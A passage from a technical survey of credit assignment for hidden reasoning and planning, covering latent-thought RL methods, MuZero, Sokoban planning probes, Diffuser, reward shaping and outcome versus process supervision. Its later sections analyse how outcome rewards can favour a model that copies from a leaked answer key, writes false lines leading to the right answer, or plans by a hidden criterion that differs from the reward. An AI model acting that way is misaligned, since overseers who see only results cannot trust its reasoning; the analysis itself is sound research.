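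SLPO also trains the model to decide when to stop thinking. You et al. first let the model answer after each possible number of thoughts and train a stopping mechanism to favour the lengths that gave right answers. They then adjust the mechanism further with reinforcement learning. Every thought in a trajectory, every answer token and the decision to stop receive the same advantage, so SLPO makes it possible to give continuous thoughts equal credit but does not identify which of them helped.

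Training with a substitute probability need not increase the real reward. You and colleagues prove that the error in the average update is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the gradient of the Gaussian's logarithm differs from that of the true distribution. They do not report how large $\varepsilon$ is. Their proof also assumes that the true distribution has a smooth density. Strictly speaking, dropout does not give it one, because there are only finitely many ways to switch units off, and each leads to a single vector.

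The method helped somewhat. You and colleagues started from models trained with COCONUT and CODI, two methods that teach continuous thoughts by imitating written reasoning. With Llama-3.2-1B and CODI, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 60.6 to 62.2 percent, averaged over three sets of arithmetic problems. With dropout turned off, as in normal use, accuracy rose only from 54.6 to 55.0 percent. Gains were larger for the weaker COCONUT version, whose accuracy in normal use rose from 22.3 to 25.0 percent.

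The trained models could use up to 12 thoughts instead of a fixed six, which makes some comparisons harder to interpret. The Llama model with CODI used 5.8 on average, so extra thoughts do not explain its improvement. A smaller GPT-2 model with CODI used 11.7, but its normal accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points. Harder problems got more thoughts, but the correlation was modest, at 0.26 on test problems.

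### Holding a thought fixed while the answer varies

A final answer depends on the thought behind it and on chance when the answer is written, so an arithmetic slip or a lucky guess can make a single answer a misleading measure of the thought's quality. In *Latent Thought Credit*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample several answers from each thought to separate its effect from chance.

Each of their thoughts is a series of vectors, and each vector is a weighted mixture of the model's word representations. Random noise in the weights makes one thought differ from another. For each question the model samples $K$ thoughts, keeps the state $s_i$ after each one fixed, and samples $M$ answers from it, with scores $r_{ij}$. Their average, $\hat\mu_i$, estimates the value of that state, much as completing a picture several times does for a noisy image. Training then uses two advantages, one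 for the vectors of the thought and one for the tokens of the answer:

$$A^{\text{think}}_i = \frac{\hat\mu_i - \text{mean}(\hat\mu)}{\text{std}(\hat\mu)}, \qquad A^{\text{ans}}_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The main experiments use two thoughts with four answers each. Suppose three answers from the first thought are right and only one from the second:

| Thought | Scores of its answers | Average | Credit for the thought | Credit for each right answer | Credit for each wrong answer |
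|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The wrong answer from the first thought now lowers the credit of its own tokens but not that of the thought. Ordinary GRPO gives the thought and answer a single shared advantage, so the same response would have lowered the thought's credit too.

If these averages are also the true chances of success, a single answer from each thought would rank the two correctly 56 percent of the time and tie them 38 percent of the time. Four answers from each would rank them correctly about 89 percent of the time. Rare reversals would remain, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies their effect. With only two thoughts, the one with the higher average always gets +1 and the other −1 unless they tie, even if their averages are 0.75 and 0.50.

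Thoughts also become harder to rank as training proceeds. On 256 grade-school problems, Zhao and colleagues measured how much correctness varied between thoughts and between answers from the same thought. Before reinforcement learning, the variance within thoughts was 1.5 times the variance between them. Afterwards the ratio was 13, mostly because different thoughts for the same question now had almost the same success rate.

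Averaging four answers divides the variance within thoughts by four, but at the end of training the remaining noise was still about three times as large as the real differences between thoughts. The error rate in ranking pairs of thoughts was 44.5 percent with four answers, counting ties as half an error, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Choosing the wrong thought did little harm at this point because the thoughts were so similar. But the update responds as strongly to an accidental difference as to a real one, so it may make sense to sample more answers late in training or to stop standardising the averages.

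On five benchmarks, Latent Thought Credit raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B to 70.2 percent, against 68.5 for GRPO and 69.3 for HRPO, which also uses hidden reasoning. With the 7B model, it averaged 75.3 percent, against 68.5 for GRPO and 74.1 for HRPO. On GSM8K, two thoughts with four answers each gave 84.5 percent, while four thoughts with two answers each gave 82.5, so judging each thought by more answers helped more than trying more thoughts.

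The method also includes a term that makes the model more likely to reproduce its highest-credit thoughts. Removing this term lowered the GSM8K score by 3.1 points, slightly more than replacing the two-level credit with ordinary GRPO advantages (2.9 points). Neither change tests the averaging by itself. Every vector within a thought gets the same credit, so Zhao and colleagues can tell which whole thought led to better answers, but not which part of it did, or whether it contained reasoning or just a guess at the answer.

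### Comparing a thought with one from another question

A cheaper way to score an intermediate state is to measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer when it continues from that state. The drawback is that an easy question can make the answer likely whatever the state contains. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance*, correct for this with a counterfactual comparison. They keep the question and the answer, but replace the state with one from the same step of another question:

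$$\Delta_t = S(z_t; x, y^*) - S(\tilde z_t; x, y^*), \qquad \Phi_t = \Delta_t - \Delta_0,$$

where $z_t$ is the thought, $\tilde z_t$ is the replacement, and $S$ is the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens.

Suppose the answer is the single token "12". The model gives it a probability of 0.6 with its own thought and 0.2 with the replacement, so $\Delta_t = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. If the probabilities at the start were 0.3 and 0.2, then $\Delta_0 = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, and the thought's potential $\Phi_t$ is about 0.69. If the question were easy and the answer had a probability of 0.9 in all four cases, the potential would be zero.

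The meaning of the score depends on the replacement. A vector from another question may contain the wrong quantities and mislead the model. A thought can then score highly because it is about the right question, even if it contains little progress toward the answer. Subtracting the difference at the start removes some of this effect, but only if the other question's states are equally misleading at both steps.

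The method, SUBLAT, turns potentials into a training signal through subtrajectory balance. Its thoughts follow a learned Gaussian distribution $P_F$, so their probability densities are exact and need no surrogate. A second distribution, $P_B$, runs in reverse and predicts each thought from the one after it. For any stretch of thoughts from step $i$ to step $j$, training reduces the square of

$$\delta_{i,j} = \Phi'_i - \Phi'_j + \frac{1}{d}\Big[\log P_F(z_i \to z_j) - \log P_B(z_j \to z_i)\Big].$$

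Here $\Phi'$ equals $\Phi$, plus one point for the last thought if it leads to the right answer. When $\delta_{i,j}$ is zero, the more a stretch raises the potential, the more likely it is in the forward direction relative to the reverse. Policy gradients keep reinforcing whatever does better than average, but this rule stops changing the model once the densities match their target.

SUBLAT applies the rule to every stretch, which makes 21 stretches for six thoughts. The longer ones add no new requirements, because $\delta_{i,j}$ is the sum of the values for the single steps between $i$ and $j$, so it balances if every single step does. They do change the penalty for errors, since several small errors in the same direction add up over a long stretch and incur a large penalty.

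With Llama-3.2-1B, SUBLAT solved 34.1 percent of GSM8K, slightly more than COCONUT's 33.2 but far less than CODI's 50.1. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, it solved 99.5 percent, more than either of them. Sampling different series of thoughts with GPT-2 raised the share of GSM8K questions with at least one right answer from 28.5 percent with one attempt to 53.2 percent with 32.

In that GPT-2 setting, replacing the counterfactual comparison with the plain probability of the answer lowered ordinary accuracy from 29.7 to 28.3 percent, and removing the balance rule lowered it to 24.9 percent. The comparison seems useful, but most of the measured benefit came from having some signal for the intermediate steps. Zeng and Zhang also report that series of thoughts ending in right answers had higher potentials on average, and that the gap grew at later steps. This is weak evidence that the potential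 identifies good reasoning, because the potential measures support for the correct answer, and a series about to produce that answer should score well.

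## Plans formed in hidden states and rewarded only by results

A right answer does not show that the continuous thoughts before it contained reasoning. Researchers can check for planning more directly in game-playing agents by comparing the contents of a hidden state with the agent's later moves. Some of these agents appear to use latent planning, meaning they represent future actions internally and revise them before acting.

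*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning. The agent must form possible sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. A fixed reaction to the input, such as always pushing the nearest box towards the nearest target, doesn't qualify even if it works well. In search over an explicit model, engineers write a program that tries moves in a simulator and compares the results, whereas in latent planning the network has to learn any such procedure from its training.

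*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a language model's representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to produce that word later and to write a context in which the word fits. A hidden state can contain information about a future action without having these effects. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters hold information compatible with a plan at a line break, but that their later output depends on the last word instead.

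### Hidden states trained to predict results

MuZero, from Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, combines an explicit search with hidden states that nobody designed. It has three networks:

$$s^0 = h(o), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The first network turns the board or screen $o$ into a hidden state. The second takes a hypothetical action $a^k$ and predicts its reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts which moves are promising ($p^k$) and the value of the state ($v^k$). Before each real move in a board game, a tree search uses these networks to run 800 simulations.

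For training, MuZero starts from a position in a recorded game, applies the second network to the next five moves, and adds up the errors in its predictions:

$$\sum_{k} \Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big].$$

The targets are the actual reward $u$, the later result $z$ and the move probabilities $\pi$ that the search produced. In board games, $z$ is the final outcome of the game for every step, so MuZero learns values from final results much as the value networks for image generators do. No term in the loss compares a hidden state with the real board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

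In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained versions of MuZero with an extra network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. In Go, the reconstructions stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but were blurry after 20. In Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout often blurred or vanished. MuZero still played well, apparently because its search could compensate for some of these errors.

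The reconstruction error was part of the training objective, so these hidden states were probably easier to read than those of an ordinary MuZero. The version with the decoder was about 89 rating points stronger in Go and scored higher in Ms. Pacman (4,529 against 3,733), but scored lower in Breakout (359 against 383). Training for readable states therefore did not consistently help or harm play, which suggests that training on results alone does little to make states readable.

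Good play also doesn't require accurate predictions everywhere. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's value predictions were less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that gathered the training data. The search partly avoids this problem by favouring moves to which the network already assigns high probability, because its predictions are better for those moves.

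### Two rooms with the same value

Value equivalence explains how an internal model can be wrong about the world and still support good decisions. A model here consists of predicted rewards and predicted next states. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the model gives the update

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they give the same updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

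Suppose there are two rooms, a door leads to the left one, and the agent can expect a score of 0.8 from either. Going through the door earns no reward by itself, and future rewards are not discounted. The table compares three models of the door, first with these values and then with the left room's value changed to 0.2.

| Where the model predicts the door leads | Value if both rooms are worth 0.8 | Value if the left room is worth 0.2 |
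|---|---|---|
| Left (correct) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Either, with equal chances | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When the two rooms have equal value, all three models predict the result perfectly, so training on values doesn't favor the correct one. This remains true if the agent always breaks a vase in the left room, unless the score penalizes the breakage. With a penalty, the left room is worth less and the wrong models make errors. MuZero's other training targets could also distinguish the rooms, for example if the rooms required different next moves.

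Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the set of policies and functions grows, until only the true model is left. But narrowing the set that far requires functions that are not the value of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) showed that several models can remain even when they must match the true values of every policy. Planning with any of them gives an optimal policy, although they may be arbitrarily wrong about features that never affect value. Under mild assumptions, minimising MuZero's loss also limits its model's error by this standard.

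More varied goals can rule out wrong world models. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from an agent's value predictions to the world model they imply. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, a single goal is usually enough to identify the model if its rewards give each state a different value. A maze with one all-or-nothing goal fails this condition because squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value.

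In experiments with a four-room maze, one goal was enough for nearly perfect recovery when moves were deterministic, four when wind disturbed them, and 20 when the agent could teleport. Training on many kinds of result can thus determine what an agent's predictions imply about the world. But the method needs the agent's values and the reward functions, and its success does not mean the hidden states represent the world in a form people can read.

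### A readable plan in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. It cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play Sokoban without an explicit model or a search program. Their network, DRC, has three memory layers that update each square's hidden numbers using those of neighbouring squares. The layers run three times before each move, and their state carries over to the next.

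The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level, gained or lost one point when a box moved onto or off a target, and received a small penalty for every move. Some of this feedback comes before the end of the level, but all of it depends on events on the board, not on the agent's hidden state. After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 percent of the standard test levels. Extra computation before the first move raised its success rate on harder levels by about five percentage points, as one would expect if it were planning.

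To look for the plan itself, Bush and colleagues labelled each square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never". They labelled the agent's own movements in a similar way. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the 32 numbers in one layer's memory at a square, to predict these labels. Each probe had only 160 weights, so it could hardly work out a plan by itself. The probes predicted the labels far better than similar probes given only the board, and the predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

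To test whether the agent uses this information, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden state along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent, with the rates for vectors from untrained probes for comparison.

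| Layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, untrained | Box's route | Box's route, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These levels were variations on 25 hand-made designs for each kind of route. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues' *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a tougher test on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing the planned direction of a box changed what happened 49 percent of the time, or 82.5 percent when counting a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Changing the agent's planned movements worked only 7 and 21 percent of the time on the same two measures. The evidence that the hidden state contains a plan for the boxes is therefore much stronger than the evidence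 for a separate plan of the agent's steps.

The agent also learned to give itself time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every move lowered its score. Its decoded plans were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster than usual during them. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

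In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung tested whether AI research agents could find the plan too. They gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, but did not give them the paper by Bush and colleagues. On average, the agents recovered 76 percent of that paper's main findings. They were better at training probes than at devising interventions, and they missed the finding that the network plans from both ends of a route. The agents' models may have seen the paper in training, but two other research systems using similar models recovered less than 20 percent, so memory alone probably does not explain the result.

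### How the network chooses a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the plan to particular channels of the hidden state, each of which holds one number per square. A high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network's weights extend these routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, a few squares per pass. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

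Erasing the memory of 37 of these path channels, chosen at random, reduced the share of levels solved by 41 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 channels that do not store paths. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other training runs. The plan is probably readable largely because the architecture gives every board square its own place in the hidden state. Even so, 21 of the network's 96 channels remained hard to interpret.

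It is less clear whether this amounts to search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that the network does not compare plans by their predicted value. The later paper shows that routes do compete, but the strength of a route is not an estimate of its reward. The path channels do not represent a route's length, even though training subtracted 0.1 points for each move. Short routes tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers were able to exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

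They consider the difference between the reward and this internal rule harmless, and in Sokoban it seems to be. Still, training on results here produced good plans through a criterion other than the reward. Because the two usually agree, the difference would be hard to detect from the agent's scores alone.

### Steering a whole plan by its predicted return

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) introduces *Diffuser*, a planner that treats a plan like an image. Its output is a grid in which each column holds one future state and action. A diffusion model trained on recorded behaviour denoises the whole grid at once, so it can revise the first and tenth actions in the same denoising step.

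As *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (2024) explains, a second network, $J$, learns to predict a plan's return, meaning its total reward, from a noisy copy. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) sets out the planning loop. At each denoising step, Diffuser fixes the first state to match the agent's actual situation and shifts the predicted mean $\mu_k$ in the direction that raises the predicted return:

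$$\tau_{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_k + \alpha\,\Sigma_k\,\nabla J(\mu_k),\ \Sigma_k\big),$$

where $\tau_k$ is the noisy plan, $\Sigma_k$ the variance of the added noise and $\alpha$ the strength of the steering. The agent carries out the first action and then plans again from wherever it ends up.

The predicted return changes the plan during generation, while the methods in earlier sections use a score to change the generator's weights. A developer can therefore switch to a new reward without retraining the diffusion model. But like the scorers trained on noisy images, the return predictor averages over recorded examples rather than over the plans the steered planner would produce.

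A successor from May 2026, *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, generates several plans from the same situation and steers each with three learned functions, one of which predicts the return. It executes the first action of the plan with the highest predicted return and discards the other plans.

Diffuser's plans are readable for a different reason than the Sokoban agent's. Diffuser is trained on states and actions in fixed positions, so it has to produce plans in the same form. The return only influences which of these plans it produces.

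### Plans considered and dropped

Bush and colleagues show a case in which the Sokoban agent first plans an obvious but blocked route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one. Suppose another agent finds the longer route immediately and makes the same moves. Both earn the same reward. More generally, the expected reward depends on a network's weights $\theta$ only through the probabilities $\pi_\theta$ of its actions:

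$$J(\theta) = J(\pi_\theta).$$

If a change to the weights alters which plans the network represents but leaves every action probability unchanged, the expected reward stays the same, and the policy gradient in that direction is zero.

Training can still affect dropped plans indirectly. A bad plan lowers the agent's score if the agent sometimes carries it out, or if it uses up passes the agent needs to find a better plan. In Sokoban, this is probably enough, since considering and rejecting a bad route is part of planning well. But if people objected to certain plans even when the agent rejected them, rewards for results would not measure how often it had considered them. Language models also have unused alternatives. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that they retain information about correct continuations that they do not write.

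Rejected plans are easier to inspect in some systems than in others. A diffusion planner's discarded candidates are lists of states and actions, which a developer could save and read. MuZero's search tree also records every move tried, although the predicted positions are hidden vectors. For the Sokoban agent, researchers first had to guess what a plan might look like and train probes to find it.

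## Whether credit from the final result can identify good intermediate behaviour

In Sokoban, training on results produced good plans through an internal rule that differs from the reward. Training can therefore work well without anyone judging the intermediate steps, but whether it favours good steps depends on what "good" means. A step can be good in at least three senses:

- it raises the expected final judgment, which is what an exact step gain measures;
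- it is correct in itself, like a valid inference or an accurate calculation, whatever happens afterwards;
- an overseer who understood it would approve of it.

These often agree, but not always. The table uses the earlier example of the shop that had 12 boxes of 7 pens and sold 5, leaving 79.

| Step | Raises the expected judgment | Correct in itself | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 12 × 7 = 84 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
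| Starts a valid method that the model usually fails to finish | No | Yes | Probably |
| Copies 79 from a leaked answer key | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes a false line that reliably leads the model to 79 | Yes | No | No |

The second sense doesn't apply to every generator. A half-denoised image may be more or less likely to become a picture that fits the prompt, but it is neither true nor false.

### Two processes with equal results

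Credit from final judgments can identify good steps only in the first sense. An exact step gain is the difference between two expected final judgments, so steps that change the expectation equally receive the same credit. Adding rewards for intermediate steps leaves the best policies unchanged if those rewards are differences in some quantity that depends only on the state. Neither kind of credit can therefore make training favour a sound process over an unsound one with the same expected final judgments.

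To test this on the pens problem, suppose a model derives the answer in one attempt out of six and is right in 90 percent of those attempts. In the other five, it writes an answer first and adds an explanation afterwards, and is right 30 percent of the time. The value at the start is then 0.4. The table shows one successful attempt of each kind.

| Attempt | Step | Value | Step gain |
|---|---|---|---|
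| Derivation | 12 × 7 = 84 | 0.4 → 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Derivation | 84 − 5 = 79 | 0.9 → 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Lucky guess | The answer is 79 | 0.4 → 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Lucky guess | Explanation added afterwards | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0 |

Both attempts earn 0.6 in total. The added explanation earns nothing whether it is valid or nonsense, because the answer check ignores it.

Over many attempts, however, the two methods receive different credit. Choosing to derive the answer raises the expected judgment from 0.4 to 0.9, while choosing to guess lowers it to 0.3, so training discourages guessing. But if the model learns a shortcut, such as recognising a familiar type of problem, that makes its guesses right 90 percent of the time, the two methods have the same expected judgment and exact credit favours neither. The argument therefore applies only to unsound methods that work as well as sound ones on the training problems.

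### Rewards that cancel over a trajectory

The claim about added rewards comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which studies reward shaping, the practice of giving a learner extra rewards to guide it towards a distant goal. Badly chosen extra rewards can change what the learner learns to do. Klassen's 2016 lecture on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

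In a simplified version, the learner loses one point for every move and gains three for each move in the right direction. Moving forward and then back gains one point overall, so the learner can collect points forever without reaching the goal. If moving back also loses three extra points, the two moves together lose two points, which removes the incentive to repeat them.

The general rule is to give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move:

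$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. The theorem is that any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best total reward the learner can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

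Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + F + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

This is the same equation for the shaped reward $R + F$, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Subtracting the potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same subtraction works for any fixed policy, so shaping also preserves policies that are nearly optimal.

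For a generator with a fixed number of steps, no discounting and a potential of zero for finished outputs, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(x_T)$, which depends only on the starting state. Suppose a designer sets the potential to 0.2 for unfinished texts that show some working and to zero for everything else. The model gains 0.2 when it first shows its working and loses 0.2 when it finishes, so the added rewards give it no net incentive to show any.

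Step gains are a case of this rule. If the potential of an unfinished state is its value, the reward is $V(x_{t-1}) - V(x_t)$ for every step except the last, and $r - V(x_1)$ for the last. These rewards are the step gains, so they can speed up learning without changing its goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make the learner settle on a worse policy by the original standard, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A developer who wants sound reasoning for its own sake has to give up the guarantee that this won't happen. Suppose a derivation succeeds 85 percent of the time and a shortcut 95 percent. A bonus for sound working makes training prefer the derivation only if it is worth more than 0.10 of the reward for a right answer and is not cancelled later. The model will then give fewer right answers.

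### How results can still favour sound reasoning

The argument compares processes with equal expected judgments, and in practice developers can make such ties rarer. They can use more varied problems, on which a shortcut that worked on a narrower set may fail, much as more varied goals rule out wrong world models under value equivalence. They can also make the final judgment stricter by having the judge read the working as well as the answer. A false explanation then lowers the score, so the lucky guess in the example no longer scores as well as the derivation. This requires the working to be visible, as in a written solution, so it can't be done for a hidden vector that leaves no trace in the output.

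Training also stops long before it reaches an optimal policy, and shaping can influence what the model learns on the way. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that lacks them but starts with different estimates of its actions' values. So if the potential favours states with visible working, the model may first find a method that shows its working, and then have little incentive to explore others.

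Ordinary policy gradients give a head start to whatever the model already does. Suppose a model has three methods: a derivation that it uses 30 percent of the time, a shortcut that it uses 10 percent of the time, and one that always fails. The first two always succeed, so the average score is 0.4. If the model chooses between methods with a softmax, the standard way to turn scores into probabilities, the update to the score of method $i$ is proportional to

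$$p_i\,(r_i - 0.4).$$

This gives 0.18 for the derivation and 0.06 for the shortcut. Both become more likely, but the derivation also becomes more likely relative to the shortcut, even though the two earn the same reward. Models that learned from human explanations may therefore keep reasoning in a human way even when training rewards only their answers. But the effect depends on how common a method is, regardless of whether it is sound. If the model had started with more shortcuts than derivations, the same rule would have favoured the shortcuts.

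Errors in estimated values can also break ties. A one-step prediction can penalise a mistake that later steps always repair, and the denoising process reward for masked diffusion models favours correct answers that were on track early. Both preferences come from the design of the credit rule. They may happen to favour sound steps, but the final judgments don't guarantee this.

### When outcomes are as informative as step rewards

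A theorem seems to suggest that credit from the final result can be enough to identify good intermediate behaviour. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares outcome supervision, which records only a trajectory's total reward, with process supervision, which records the reward for each step. It proves that learning from existing data is not fundamentally harder with outcome supervision, apart from factors that grow moderately with the number of steps.

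Their method fits a model of step rewards $\hat r$ whose sum matches the recorded total $R$ for each trajectory $\tau$:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2.$$

It then labels every step with the fitted reward and trains on those labels. The estimate of a new policy's expected reward has an error of at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

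where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward models and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. The coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a given state and how often the old data include it.

The theorem is surprising because this coefficient measures how well the data cover single actions rather than whole trajectories, even though the data contain only totals. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random at each of ten steps, and the new one always takes the first. The new policy's trajectory is then 1,024 times as common as it was in the data. But if the states do not record earlier choices, each single action is only twice as common, and this is the ratio the bound uses.

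The proof works because many trajectories pass through the same state. Among these trajectories, what happens before that state is independent of what happens after it. If errors in the first part varied a lot, errors in the second part could not reliably cancel them, and the totals would not fit.

Jia and colleagues point out that this advantage mostly disappears for a language model that writes token by token, because its last state contains the whole text. The coefficient is about as large as the one for whole trajectories. Going from 10 steps to 50 while keeping the bound fixed requires 125 times as many trajectories. Jia and colleagues also extend the result to comparisons between pairs of trajectories under the Bradley-Terry formula, where the bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

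The theorem is consistent with the argument about equal results because it assumes that the recorded total is the sum of the true step rewards. Under that assumption, process supervision provides the same total as outcome supervision, but broken down by step. Suppose people gave one point to each sound step. A sound three-step derivation would earn three points, and one with a false first step would earn two. But an answer check would record 1 for both if they reached the right answer. Data from answer checks doesn't contain the people's totals, so collecting more of it can't reveal them.

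Even when the assumption holds, totals do not fully determine the step rewards. If two sets of step rewards give the same total for every possible trajectory, the differences between them sum to zero over each trajectory. Because the same continuation can follow any route to a given state, the differences must sum to the same amount on every route to that state. That amount depends only on the state, so it is a potential, and Ng and colleagues showed that changing rewards by differences in a potential does not change which policy is best. Outcome data can therefore be enough to identify the best policy but not which steps deserved the reward.

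### Advantages and Q-functions as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also examine a common way of producing step rewards from outcomes, which is to complete a trajectory many times from each step and see how often it succeeds. The result can serve as a Q-function, the expected total reward after an action, or as an advantage, which subtracts the value of the state before the action. For a fixed reference policy $\mu$,

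$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s).$$

In a generator whose only reward comes at the end, $Q^\mu$ is the value after a step and $A^\mu$ is the step gain.

They prove that advantages are safe to use as step rewards, whatever the reference policy. For any new policy $\pi$, the advantages along its trajectories add up on average to its improvement over the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu),$$

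where $J$ is the expected final reward. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, the policy with the highest total advantage is also the policy with the best results. Q-functions have no such property, and Jia and colleagues construct a case in which maximising their sum costs at least a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1.

For example, a model might start by going left, which always leads to a score of 0.8, or right, where the last of three steps determines whether it scores 1 or 0. The reference policy goes each way half the time and, after going right, makes the correct last move only 20 percent of the time, so its value at the start is 0.5. A better policy would go right and always make the correct last move.

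| Route | Final score | Q-values at the three steps | Sum | Advantages at the three steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | +0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3 |
| Right, correct last move | 1.0 | 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.3, 0, +0.8 | 0.5 |

Adding the Q-values together counts the expected result three times, which favours the route that looks good for longest, while adding advantages counts each change in the expected result once. If training instead credits each step only with its own Q-value and compares actions from the same state, subtracting the state's value to get the advantage changes only the noise in the training signal. The DenseGRPO experiment that left out the earlier score is an example of this case.

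### People judging each step

A judgment of the process can contain information that a judgment of the final result lacks. The modern debate about the value of process judgments began with mathematics problems that language models solve in writing. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for grade-school problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports that both kinds of feedback led to similar final performance in that study, but feedback on steps reduced the number of right answers reached by wrong reasoning, a difference that could not be seen by measuring answers alone.

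Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The team collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, choosing mostly solutions that looked convincing but had wrong answers.

They used the labels to train a process reward model to predict whether each step is correct, and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps. One doubtful step can therefore lower the score sharply. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model to predict only whether the final answer is right.

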